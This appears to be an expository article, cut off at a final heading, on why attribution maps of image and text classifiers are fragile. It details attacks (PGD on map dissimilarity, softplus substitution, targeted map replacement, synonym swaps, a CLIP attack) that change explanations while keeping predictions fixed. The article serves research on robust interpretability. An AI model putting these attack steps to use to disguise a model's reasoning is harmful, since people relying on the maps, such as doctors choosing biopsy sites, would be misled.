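# Robust attributions and attribution alignment: why explanations of neural networks are fragile and how training can stabilise them

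## Attribution maps, and what it means for one to be robust

An attribution map scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to a neural network's output. For a photograph, the parts are usually pixels, and software draws the scores over the picture as a heat map. For a sentence, they are words. Developers use the maps to work out why a network makes mistakes, and a doctor might use one to see which region of a scan led a network to report a tumour. Nobody can get that information by reading the network itself, because it may consist of many millions of numbers.

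Attribution maps are fragile. It is often possible to change a photograph imperceptibly and get a very different map while the network's answer stays the same. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) lists several remedies, including smoother functions inside the network, extra penalties during training, and training on deliberately perturbed inputs. Another family of methods, attribution alignment, adds a training term that pulls the network's maps toward a chosen reference map. What any of these methods achieves depends on how the map is defined and what counts as a change in it.

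### Classifiers and their gradients

A classifier takes an input $x$, a list of $d$ numbers such as pixel brightnesses, and returns one score for every class it can recognise. These raw scores are called logits, and $S_c(x)$ denotes the logit of class $c$. The predicted class is the one with the highest logit. Most classifiers then apply the softmax function, $P_c = e^{S_c}/\sum_j e^{S_j}$, which turns the logits into probabilities. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, preferred logits because the probability of "dog" can rise merely because the score for "cat" has fallen.

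*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) defines an attribution method as a function that takes a model, an input and a class and returns $d$ numbers, one per input feature. Those numbers are the attribution map. Many methods build the map from the input gradient $\nabla_x S_c(x)$, the list of partial derivatives $\partial S_c/\partial x_i$ of the logit $S_c$ for class $c$. Each entry is the rate at which the logit changes when feature $i$ changes slightly and the other features stay fixed. Backpropagation, which also computes the gradients for training, computes the whole list in one backward pass.

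### From the saliency map to SmoothGrad

Simonyan and colleagues made a saliency map by taking the absolute value of each entry of the gradient (for a colour pixel, the largest of its three channels). Their argument starts from a linear classifier, $S_c(x) = w^\top x + b$, where the size of each weight $w_i$ gives the importance of feature $i$. A deep network is far from linear, but near any input $x_0$ a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function whose weights are the gradient at $x_0$.

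The approximation holds only near $x_0$, so a saliency map can miss the effect of a larger change in a feature. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with one feature, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is $z$ for positive $z$ and 0 otherwise. The output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$, then stays constant. At $x=2$ the gradient is 0, so the saliency map gives the only feature no credit, although moving it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

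Their remedy, integrated gradients (IG), compares the input with a baseline $x'$, a neutral input such as an all-black image, and adds up the gradients along the straight line between the two:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the network's output for the class in question. In the one-feature network, with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half. The integral is ½, and IG is 2 × ½ = 1, exactly the change in the output. That match is no accident. IG satisfies an axiom named completeness:

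$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

so the attributions divide the whole change in output among the features with nothing left over. In practice a program replaces the integral with a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues put the cost at 20 to 300 calls to the network.

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, started from a different defect: raw gradient maps look noisy, with bright pixels scattered over parts of the picture that seem irrelevant. They took an image, moved it a tiny distance in a random direction, and plotted the partial derivatives for a single pixel along the way. The two ends of the path looked the same to a person and the network classified every image on it correctly, yet the derivatives changed sharply. A gradient that fluctuates like this means little at any one exact point, so SmoothGrad averages the map over noisy copies of the input:

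$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x + \eta_k), \qquad \eta_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

where $M_c$ is the ordinary gradient map and each $\eta_k$ is a fresh draw of random noise. Noise of 10% to 20% of the image's range of values gave the best-looking maps, and beyond about 50 copies little changed. "Best-looking" is the right word, since Smilkov and colleagues judged the results by eye. They also allowed that the scattered pixels in a raw map might be an accurate picture of what the network does.

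Grad-CAM and SHAP also come up often. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) weights the feature maps of a network's last convolutional layer by the gradients of the class score and adds them into a coarse heat-map. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduces SHAP, which gives each feature its Shapley value from game theory. This is the feature's average effect on the expected output over all possible orders of revealing the features.

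These methods can disagree even about very simple functions. Sundararajan and colleagues take $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). IG assigns the whole change of 1 to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller number all along the straight line from baseline to input. Shapley values average over orderings and give each feature ½. Both answers are computed correctly, but they rest on different assumptions. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that every such method defines importance through assumptions of its own, such as the choice of baseline or path. Researchers therefore have no correct map to compare against, so they judge methods by properties that a good map should have, of which robustness is one of the most studied.

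### The largest change nearby

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, who devised some of the first attacks on attribution maps, set the matter out as a search problem. Write $A(x)$ for the map at input $x$, and $\delta$ for a change to the input. The search is for

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(A(x),\, A(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon, \quad \mathrm{class}(x+\delta) = \mathrm{class}(x)$$

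where $D$ measures how dissimilar two maps are. The bound $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$ lets each pixel move by at most $\epsilon$, which keeps the altered image inside a small box around the original (an "L-infinity ball"). The condition on the class requires the prediction to stay the same. Attributional robustness is high when this maximum is small. Ghorbani and colleagues rescale each map so that its scores sum to one before comparing, since doubling every score leaves the relative importance of the features as it was.

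The motivating example comes from pathology. Two images look identical, and a network correctly labels both malignant, but the maps highlight different regions. A doctor who used the map to choose a biopsy site would take tissue from a different place for each image, even though the label is the same.

*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) defines a closely related measure, max-sensitivity, as the largest distance between $A(x)$ and $A(y)$ for any $y$ within radius $r$ of $x$, with no condition on the prediction. Nobody can check every point in the ball, so researchers estimate the maximum by sampling. For example, *FRInGe* (2026) draws ten random perturbations with entries between −0.02 and 0.02 and reports the largest change in the rescaled map per unit of perturbation. A sampled maximum can never exceed the true one, and ten draws can easily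 miss the worst case, so a map may look steadier than it is.

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, argue that an unchanged label is too weak a test of whether two predictions are the same. Suppose the logit for "dog" falls from 12 to 6 while the logit for "cat" stays at 5. The label is still "dog", but the network's output has changed a lot, so perhaps the attribution map should change too. Kiourti and colleagues therefore count two inputs as similar only if the logit of the predicted class also stays within a set distance. They average the change in the map over such inputs, whereas Ghorbani and colleagues look for the maximum change.

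Kiourti and colleagues want to score the attribution method independently of how well the network was trained, which is sensible when choosing between IG and SHAP. The result of the search problem above, however, depends on both the method and the network. People who train networks for stable explanations rely on the network's influence, because they keep the method fixed, say IG, and change the network until its maps are stable.

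### Stable, faithful and plausible are different things

Prediction robustness is how well the predicted label withstands small adversarial changes, meaning changes chosen to make the network fail. The pathology case shows that the map can change even when the label doesn't. Attributional robustness requires the map to stay stable only where the prediction is stable. If an attack changes the label, the map should change too, and *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) requires that change to be significant.

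Neither property establishes whether the map is right. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, from plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. They think it is dangerous to conflate the two. For example, a judge who sees an explanation alongside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend will assume the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst outcome.

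An explanation's usefulness doesn't prove that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with this system by trusting it when the highlights look sensible, even though the highlighted words would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

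A map can also be perfectly stable and false. Take a network with two features whose output is $3x_1$, so that $x_2$ has no effect, and a program that prints the map (0, 3) for every input. No perturbation can change this map, and its max-sensitivity is zero. Yet it credits the feature that the network ignores. Yeh and colleagues have a measure that catches the error. Their infidelity is

$$\mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I^\top A(x) - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

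the average squared gap between the change in output that the map implies for a perturbation $I$ and the change that actually happens. Lower $x_1$ by 1: the output falls by 3, the map implies a fall of 0, and the squared gap is 9. The gradient, (3, 0), has no gap at all. It is also just as stable, because this network is linear.

Stability is still linked to faithfulness under the assumption, which Jacovi and Goldberg find in much of the literature, that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar. If that is true, a map that jumps between two near-identical inputs with near-identical outputs cannot be faithful at both. A stable map may still be unfaithful. The assumption is also open to doubt, because a saliency map is the exact derivative at each point, so even when it jumps, it describes the local slope correctly at both inputs. On that view the fault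 lies in the network, which is a reason to change the training.

Some evidence suggests that robustness and faithfulness need not conflict. Yeh and colleagues report that moderately smoothing an explanation over nearby inputs usually lowers both its sensitivity and its infidelity.

### Adversarial training

The standard way to make predictions robust is adversarial training, and much of the work on stable attributions borrows its machinery. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as a min-max problem:

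$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Ordinary training picks the network's parameters $\theta$ to minimise the loss $L$ on the training examples, where $L$ measures error on the correct label $y$. Adversarial training instead minimises the loss on the version of each example inside the box that has the highest loss. The inner maximum finds that version, which is an attack on the network, and the outer minimum trains the network against it.

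Projected gradient descent (PGD) handles the inner problem. It starts from the example, or from a random point in the box, and repeats

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

Each step moves every pixel by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. (The "descent" in the name refers to descending the negative of the loss.) The projection $\Pi$ then moves any pixel that has left the box back to the box's edge. With $\epsilon = 8$, a pixel that started at 120 must finish between 112 and 128. The training algorithm then updates $\theta$ to lower the loss on the resulting image and goes on to the next batch.

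PGD may not find the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This suggests that methods using only gradients will rarely find much higher losses, though isolated points with higher losses might exist. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks were more than 89% accurate on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 46% accurate on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs.

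An attack on an explanation can use the same loop, with the loss replaced by the dissimilarity $D$ between maps. In *Robust Attribution Regularization*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019) use "robust attribution" for attributions that change little when the input changes slightly, and they train networks directly for that property. Below, the term instead means a map computed from an adversarially trained network, which is trained to keep its predictions steady. Such a map is not necessarily stable, so its stability has to be measured.

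### Putting a number on the difference between two maps

Suppose that an input has five features, and that a small perturbation changes its map as follows.

| Feature | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Score after | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Rank before | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Rank after | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

Top-k intersection is the share of the $k$ highest-scored features that the two maps have in common. For $k=2$, the top features are a and b in both maps, so the intersection is 100%. For $k=3$, the third feature is c in the old map and e in the new one, so the maps share two of three features, or 67%.

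Spearman's rank correlation uses the difference $d_i$ between each feature's two ranks. With $n$ features and no ties, it is $\rho = 1 - 6\sum d_i^2 / (n(n^2-1))$. The squared differences are 1, 1, 4, 0 and 4, which sum to 10, so $\rho = 1 - 60/120 = 0.5$. $\rho$ is 1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

Kendall's rank correlation has the same range but compares features in pairs. The five features make ten pairs. Six keep their order and four (a–b, c–d, c–e and d–e) swap, so $\tau = (6-4)/10 = 0.2$.

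Cosine similarity compares the directions of the two score vectors, not the ranks of their entries. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. The dot product here is 0.265. Both maps contain the same five numbers in a different order, so each has squared length 0.285, and the similarity is 0.265/0.285 ≈ 0.93.

The same perturbation therefore gives 1, 0.67, 0.5, 0.2 or 0.93, depending on the measure. The cosine is high because the two large scores dominate it, while Kendall's measure gives a swap between two minor features the same weight as a swap at the top. The choice of measure can therefore make a training method look better or worse.

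The measures can differ just as widely on real images. Chen and colleagues attacked the IG maps of a windflower photograph while the networks still classified the flower correctly. For an ordinarily trained network, the Kendall correlation between the maps before and after the attack was 0.26, and the top-1000 intersection was 0.1%, meaning that only one of the thousand most important pixels remained in the top thousand. For a network they had trained to keep its attributions stable, the figures were 0.70 and 60%.

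## How a small change to the input alters an explanation

Chen and colleagues constructed their altered windflower photograph deliberately. An attacker who has a network's weights can calculate how its attribution map responds to each pixel, then repeatedly adjust all the pixels by a small amount in the direction that changes the map most. Ghorbani and colleagues described such an attack in 2017, and many later attacks follow the same pattern.

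### The iterative attack

The attack runs projected gradient descent on the dissimilarity $D$ between the original map and the current one. Starting from the original image $x^0$, the attacker repeats

$$x^{p} = \Pi\big(x^{p-1} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x D(x^0, x^{p-1}))\big)$$

with the step size $\alpha$ and the projection $\Pi$ playing the same parts as in adversarial training. Ghorbani and colleagues took 300 steps with $\alpha = 0.5$. If $\epsilon = 8$, a pixel that always moves the same way hits its limit after 16 steps, which leaves plenty of time to change course.

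The attacker ignores the label while increasing $D$. At the end, the attacker discards any images produced along the way that the network classifies differently from the original, and keeps the remaining image with the largest $D$.

Ghorbani and colleagues tried three versions of $D$. In each, $A$ is the rescaled map.

- The top-k attack uses $D = -\sum_{i \in B} A_i(x)$, where $B$ is the set of $k$ features that scored highest in the original map. It drains score from those features, with no control over where the score goes.
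- The mass-center attack uses $D = \|C(x) - C(x^0)\|_2$, where $C(x) = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}(x)\,(i,j)$ is the map's centre of mass. It pushes the bright area as far across the picture as it can.
- The targeted attack uses $D = \sum_{i \in R} A_i(x)$, where $R$ is a region that the attacker has picked. It gathers score there.

The choice matters because, in the five-feature map above, features a and b together hold 0.70 of the score both before and after the perturbation. A top-2 attack would therefore show no progress, even though Kendall's correlation has fallen to 0.2.

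This attack is hard to carry out on the many image classifiers built from ReLU units, each of which either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero. As long as no unit switches between the two, the network's output is a linear function of the image, so its gradient is constant. The saliency map is therefore constant within small regions and jumps at their borders. Inside a region the gradient of $D$ is zero, so the attacker cannot use it to choose a direction to move in.

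Ghorbani and colleagues get round this by replacing ReLU, only while they compute the attack, with a smooth approximation called softplus:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + e^{\beta z})$$

The slope of softplus rises gradually from 0 to 1. With $\beta = 10$, for example, the slope is 0.27 at $z = -0.1$ and 0.73 at $z = 0.1$, where ReLU's slope is 0 and 1. The attacker runs gradient ascent on the smooth copy of the network, then tests the finished image on the original, where the attack also works.

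### What the attack did, and what random noise did

The main test used 512 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, classified all 512 correctly. Ghorbani and colleagues attacked plain gradient maps, IG, and DeepLIFT, a method that passes scores back through the network according to how far each neuron's activation differs from its activation on a reference input. The top-k and mass-center attacks did about equal damage, as measured by top-1000 intersection and rank correlation. The predicted labels stayed the same and the network's confidence hardly changed. IG was the hardest of the three to attack, but its maps still changed considerably. In one targeted attack, the network still recognised a trailer truck while the map shifted to a cloud above it.

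The random-noise baseline is arguably more worrying than the attacks because it needs no adversary. Randomly raising or lowering every pixel value by 8 left, on average, less than 30% of the top 1000 pixels in the top 1000, for all three kinds of map. But the noise changed the overall shape of the maps little, and top-k overlap can exaggerate the damage because it counts a pixel as lost even when a neighbouring pixel replaces it. The mass-center attack produced the most visible changes.

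Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, added random noise to 1,735 ImageNet images and compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of two larger networks, ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet. The average Spearman correlation between the gradient maps before and after the noise was about 36 times higher for the adversarially trained versions. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, the ordinary networks must have averaged less than 0.03, which is practically no agreement. The method was the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the network. Ghorbani and colleagues also attribute their own results to the network.

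(Some instability does come from the methods. LIME, which estimates importance from randomly masked copies of an image, can give Bansal and colleagues a different map when they change nothing but the random seed.)

### Choosing the new map in advance

In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) choose what the whole heat map will look like, whereas a targeted attack like Ghorbani's chooses only a region. In their opening example, the heat map of a slightly altered photograph spells out "this explanation was manipulated".

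They run gradient descent on the altered image $x'$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \|A(x') - A^{t}\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x') - g(x)\|^2$$

where $A^t$ is the target map and $g$ is the network's output for all classes. The first term pulls the map toward the target, the second holds the output still, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between them. The loss has no term for the size of the change to the image. Dombrowski and colleagues start from the original, keep the pixels within their valid range, and measure afterwards how similar the two images are. The changes turn out to be hardly visible. Here too they replace ReLU with softplus during the attack, usually raising $\beta$ from 10 to 100 along the way so that the smooth copy comes closer and closer to the real network.

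They attacked 100 images for each of six attribution methods on VGG-16, an older convolutional network. The methods were the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, IG, and three that use modified rules for passing scores backward (guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and pattern attribution). In each run, they drew two random ImageNet images and perturbed one so that its map would match the other's, for example giving a picture of a dog the map of a cat. All six methods produced maps that closely resembled the targets. No classification changed, and the median change in the output was on the order of 0.001. Results were similar on ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121, and the attack also worked on CIFAR-10.

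That figure of 0.001 largely answers Kiourti and colleagues' objection that the output can change a lot even when the label doesn't. Class probabilities can still stay nearly constant while the logits change, especially when the network is nearly certain, but in the tests on other architectures Dombrowski and colleagues also kept the logits roughly constant. They trace the change in the explanation to the curvature of the network's output.

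The older methods are still vulnerable. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) describes a targeted attack that preserves the logits and tests it on gradient, gradient × input, guided backpropagation, IG and LRP. In its goldfish example, the maps from these methods no longer show the evidence for the fish, while the map from the paper's own method, SRD, still does. This comparison is weak evidence for SRD because SRD's developers made it, but the failure of the other methods agrees with the 2019 results.

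### A shift that the network cancels

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) changed saliency maps without searching for a perturbation. They added the same constant to every input and adjusted the first layer's biases to cancel it, so no prediction changed.

For example, a single neuron with weight 2 and bias 0 outputs 1 when its input is 0.5. If we subtract 1 from the input and raise the bias to 2, the output is still 2 × (−0.5) + 2 = 1, and the gradient is still 2. But gradient × input changes from 1 to −1, and so does integrated gradients (IG) with a baseline of zero. If the baseline is instead the darkest value in the data, it shifts with the input, from 0 to −1, and IG gives 1 both times.

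Kindermans and colleagues found this pattern on MNIST, where gradient maps stayed identical while gradient × input and zero-baseline integrated gradients (IG) changed. Using a black image as the baseline kept IG's maps stable under a uniform shift, but not under a checkerboard-shaped shift, which then appeared in the heat map.

The experiment alters the network as well as the input, so it isn't an attribution attack in the usual sense. The change in the zero-baseline IG map is also arguably not an error. After the shift, zero stands for white instead of black, so IG compares the input with a different reference image. Still, the experiment shows that a routine preprocessing choice can change an attribution map without changing any predictions.

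### Transformers, and attackers who know less

Since about 2020, many image models have been vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and use a mechanism called attention to pass information between them. Their activation functions are typically smooth already, as *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* points out, so an attacker does not need to replace them with softplus. Maps made from the attention weights can also be manipulated.

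An attacker may not even need gradients. Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *eXIAA*, use only the predictions and explanations that a system returns, plus a stock of other images. Suppose the network's first choice for a picture is "dog" and its second is "cat". They take the cat picture that the network is most confident about, request its attribution map, and find the pixel values that count most in favour of "cat". They then blend those values faintly into the dog picture at the same positions:

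$$\hat{x}_i = (1-\alpha)\,x_i + \alpha\,\bar{x}_i$$

where $x$ is the dog, $\bar{x}$ the cat, and $\alpha$ lies between 0.03 and 0.15. At 0.03 no value can move by more than about 8 on a scale of 255, but at 0.15 it can move by 38, which may well be visible.

This single step changed saliency, IG and DeepLIFT SHAP maps considerably more than Gaussian noise did at the same $\alpha$. It worked better on the transformer Pesce and colleagues tested, ViT-B/16, than on ResNet-18. However, this evidence is weaker than it appears because they measure the total absolute change in the map relative to the original's total. A map whose scores all doubled would count as 100% changed even though every feature kept its relative importance.

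How fragile a transformer's explanations are depends on the attribution method. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on eight networks, adding small input noise and measuring max-sensitivity, where a higher score means a less stable explanation. Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, scored 0.19 on a convolutional network and 17.18 on the transformer ViT-B/16. Attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of successive layers, scored only 0.090 on ViT-B/16, but its maps were nearly flat, so there was little for the noise to change.

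*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026) presents the most direct recent attack on a current type of model: CLIP, which matches images to text. CLIP's heat map shows how similar each patch of the image is to a given phrase, while its prediction comes from a single summary of the whole image. One loss term in the attack makes selected patches more similar to a phrase such as "ground", while a second keeps the prediction at "bench".

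On ImageNet, the attack of Babadi and Karimipour changed no class probability by more than 0.004 across three versions of CLIP. The highest-scoring patches before and after the attack had an "intersection over union" of 0.45 to 0.55. This is the number of shared patches divided by the number of patches in either set. It is a stricter measure than top-k intersection, so these scores mean that roughly 62% to 71% of the top patches remained in the top set. On Flickr30k, another set of photographs, the scores were 0.73 to 0.87, or about 84% to 93%. The attack therefore changes part of the map, and on some data only a small part, which is far less than the wholesale replacement that Dombrowski and colleagues achieved on VGG-16.

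### Swapping words

A word can't be changed slightly, the way a pixel can be changed by one part in 255, so Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, replace words with synonyms. Their algorithm, TextExplanationFooler, first masks each word in turn to measure how much the attribution map changes. Starting with the word that changed the map most, it tries up to 15 synonyms with the same part of speech for each word and keeps the one that changes the map most without changing the predicted label. It skips common words like "the" and stops when it has replaced a set share of the text. The attacker needs the model's outputs and explanations but not its gradients.

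Ivankay and colleagues tested the attack on five datasets and six kinds of model, including the transformers BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. It changed explanations more than random synonym replacement did on every dataset and model. For a news story about a Romanian air base, the Pearson correlation between the IG scores before and after the attack fell to −0.07, while the model's confidence in the category "World" fell only from 0.99 to 0.97. For a film review, the correlation fell to 0.18. No architecture was clearly more robust for saliency maps or IG, though transformers' attention weights were somewhat more robust, except in BERT's later layers.

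A reader would notice these edits. In the news story the algorithm replaced "Rumsfeld" with "Clinton", which is not a synonym, and in the review it replaced "power" with "wattage". One could reasonably expect a map to change somewhat when a sentence names a different politician. The precomputed replacement lists that Ivankay and colleagues built for attacking models they could not query have the same problem. They replace "movie" with "cinematographic" and "said" with "avowed", though they still lowered the correlations.

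*Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (2021) presents a similar search, ExplainFooler, which may alter up to half of a text's important words. *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (2022) measures robustness by both how much the map changes and how noticeable the edit is. Its attack takes substitute words from a language model that uses the surrounding context. The resulting sentences are more fluent than those of earlier attacks and change the explanations more.

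There is less evidence for models that generate text. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes a known instability in which paraphrasing a prompt or reordering its contents can change the attributions without really changing the output. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) report a related weakness in a different kind of explanation, which translates a language model's internal activations into human-readable concepts. Tiny changes to the input altered the concepts while the activations barely changed.

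## Why curved networks give fragile explanations

Attacks on gradient maps work because neural networks are curved: the gradient of the output turns as the input moves. Where it turns quickly, a small step gives a very different map. (Attention maps are a separate case, since this kind of curvature does not govern them.)

### The Hessian

Each entry of the gradient is itself a function of the input, so it has its own first-order Taylor expansion. For a logit $S$ and a small perturbation $\delta$,

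$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}(x+\delta) \approx \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}(x) + \sum_j \frac{\partial^2 S}{\partial x_i\, \partial x_j}\,\delta_j$$

The second derivatives form a matrix $H$, the Hessian, and the expansion becomes

$$\nabla S(x+\delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H\delta$$

A linear model, $S = w^\top x + b$, has a Hessian of zero. Its gradient is $w$ at every input, so no attack can change its saliency map. IG still varies slightly with the input, because it multiplies each weight by the distance from the baseline. With a black baseline, brightening a pixel from 120 to 128 raises its IG score by 7%, a predictable change that is much smaller than those produced by attacks on curved networks.

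*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses the approximation to bound the change in the gradient. Within a distance $r$ of $x$, the gradient changes by at most $r$ times the largest absolute eigenvalue of $H$, to first order. For images, $r$ can be large even when each pixel value changes only slightly. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a change of eight levels out of 255 is about 0.031. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so changing each by 0.031 moves the image a distance of $0.031 \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 12$.

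ReLU networks don't fit this argument neatly, because all the curvature of a logit sits at the borders between linear regions and the Hessian inside them is zero. One way to handle this is to treat ReLU as softplus with a very large $\beta$, which spreads each jump in the gradient over a very narrow strip. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* instead takes the gradient of the log-probability. The softmax function is curved, so the Hessian of $-\log P_c$ inside a linear region is

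$$W\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top\big)W^\top$$

where $p$ lists the class probabilities and the columns of $W$ are the gradients of the logits. This is generally not zero, so an attacker can follow it without swapping any activations. It still leaves out the jumps at the borders, and so may understate how fragile a map is.

### Why one unit is not enough

Ghorbani and colleagues work through the simplest nonlinear model, a single unit $S = g(w^\top x)$, where $g$ is a smooth function. Its gradient is $g'(w^\top x)\,w$ and its Hessian is $g''(w^\top x)\,w w^\top$. The relative change in the score of feature $i$ is therefore

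$$\frac{(H\delta)_i}{(\nabla S)_i} = \frac{g''(w^\top x)\,(w^\top\delta)\,w_i}{g'(w^\top x)\,w_i} = \frac{g''(w^\top x)}{g'(w^\top x)}\; w^\top\delta$$

An attacker who can change each feature by at most $\epsilon$ maximises $w^\top\delta$ by choosing $\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(w)$, which gives $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, or $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. Ghorbani and colleagues assume that preprocessing and weight decay keep the Euclidean lengths of $x$ and $w$ roughly fixed, so $g'$ and $g''$ don't grow with the number of features, but the sum of the absolute weights does. If $w$ has length 1 and its $d$ weights all have the same absolute value, each absolute weight is $1/\sqrt{d}$ and they add up to $\sqrt{d}$. This sum is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, and 388 for a 224 × 224 colour image, so the same $\epsilon$ has seven times the effect on the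 larger image.

In their experiments, maps for CIFAR-10 were indeed harder to change than maps for ImageNet. But they used a different network for each dataset, so image size may not be the only reason.

This model is a problematic explanation of the attacks because its final expression doesn't depend on $i$. Every feature's score changes by the same factor, which Ghorbani and colleagues' rescaling cancels, so the model isn't fragile at all by their measure.

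The one-unit model also fails to show how a map can change while the prediction stays the same. As Ghorbani and colleagues point out, the direction $\mathrm{sgn}(w)$ is the best attack on both the map and the prediction in such a model. If an attacker holds the score fixed by holding $w^\top x$ fixed, the gradient does not change either.

A more recent analysis has the same limit. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, prove for a one-unit model that

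$$\|\nabla S(x+\delta) - \nabla S(x)\| \le \sup|g''|\;\|w\|^2\,\|\delta\|$$

The bound is correct, but the gradient on the left is always a multiple of $w$, so the bound only limits how much the map grows or shrinks. Their bound for IG is more informative, because IG maps can change direction even in this model:

$$\|\Delta\mathrm{IG}\| \le \Big(\sup|g'|\,\|w\| + \tfrac{1}{2}\sup|g''|\,\|w\|^2\,\|x - x'\|\Big)\|\delta\|$$

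The first term is the mild change that also occurs in a linear model. The ½ in the second term comes from averaging along the path, because if the input moves by $\delta$, the point halfway to the baseline $x'$ moves by only $\delta/2$. This halving may partly explain why IG was the hardest of Ghorbani's three methods to attack.

### Two units can turn the map

For the direction of the gradient to change, the model needs at least two units with weights that point in different directions. Take

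$$f(x) = \mathrm{softplus}_\beta(x_1) + \mathrm{softplus}_\beta(x_2)$$

and move the input from (0.05, −0.05) to (−0.05, 0.05). The move swaps the two values, and $f$ treats both features alike, so the output is the same at both ends. The slope of softplus is $1/(1+e^{-\beta z})$, which gives the following gradients.

| | $\beta = 100$ | $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at (0.05, −0.05) | (0.993, 0.007) | (0.512, 0.488) |
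| Gradient at (−0.05, 0.05) | (0.007, 0.993) | (0.488, 0.512) |
| Cosine similarity | 0.013 | 0.999 |
| Top feature | $x_1$, then $x_2$ | $x_1$, then $x_2$ |

With $\beta = 100$, nearly all the credit moves from one feature to the other, and the gradient turns by 89 degrees. With $\beta = 1$, it turns by about 3 degrees. But the top feature changes in both cases, so both networks have a top-1 intersection of zero and a rank correlation of −1. Low curvature keeps the change in the scores small, but a small change can still reverse the order of two nearly tied scores.

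Ghorbani and colleagues give a general version for a network with one hidden layer, $S = \sum_j v_j\, g(w_j^\top x)$. The gradient changes by approximately

$$\sum_j v_j\, g''(w_j^\top x)\,(w_j^\top\delta)\,w_j$$

so each unit pulls the map toward or away from its own weights $w_j$, by its own amount. If the weight vectors are at right angles to one another, the step that changes the map most runs along the weights of a single unit. The step that changes the score most runs along the gradient, which usually mixes the weights of many units. An attacker can therefore do a lot of damage to the map and little to the score.

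They also measured the angle between these two directions on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and reported that the two kinds of fragility can be orthogonal. Two random directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions are nearly orthogonal too, so the angle isn't remarkable in itself. But it means an attacker can hold the prediction fixed and still change the explanation almost as much.

### The surface of equal output

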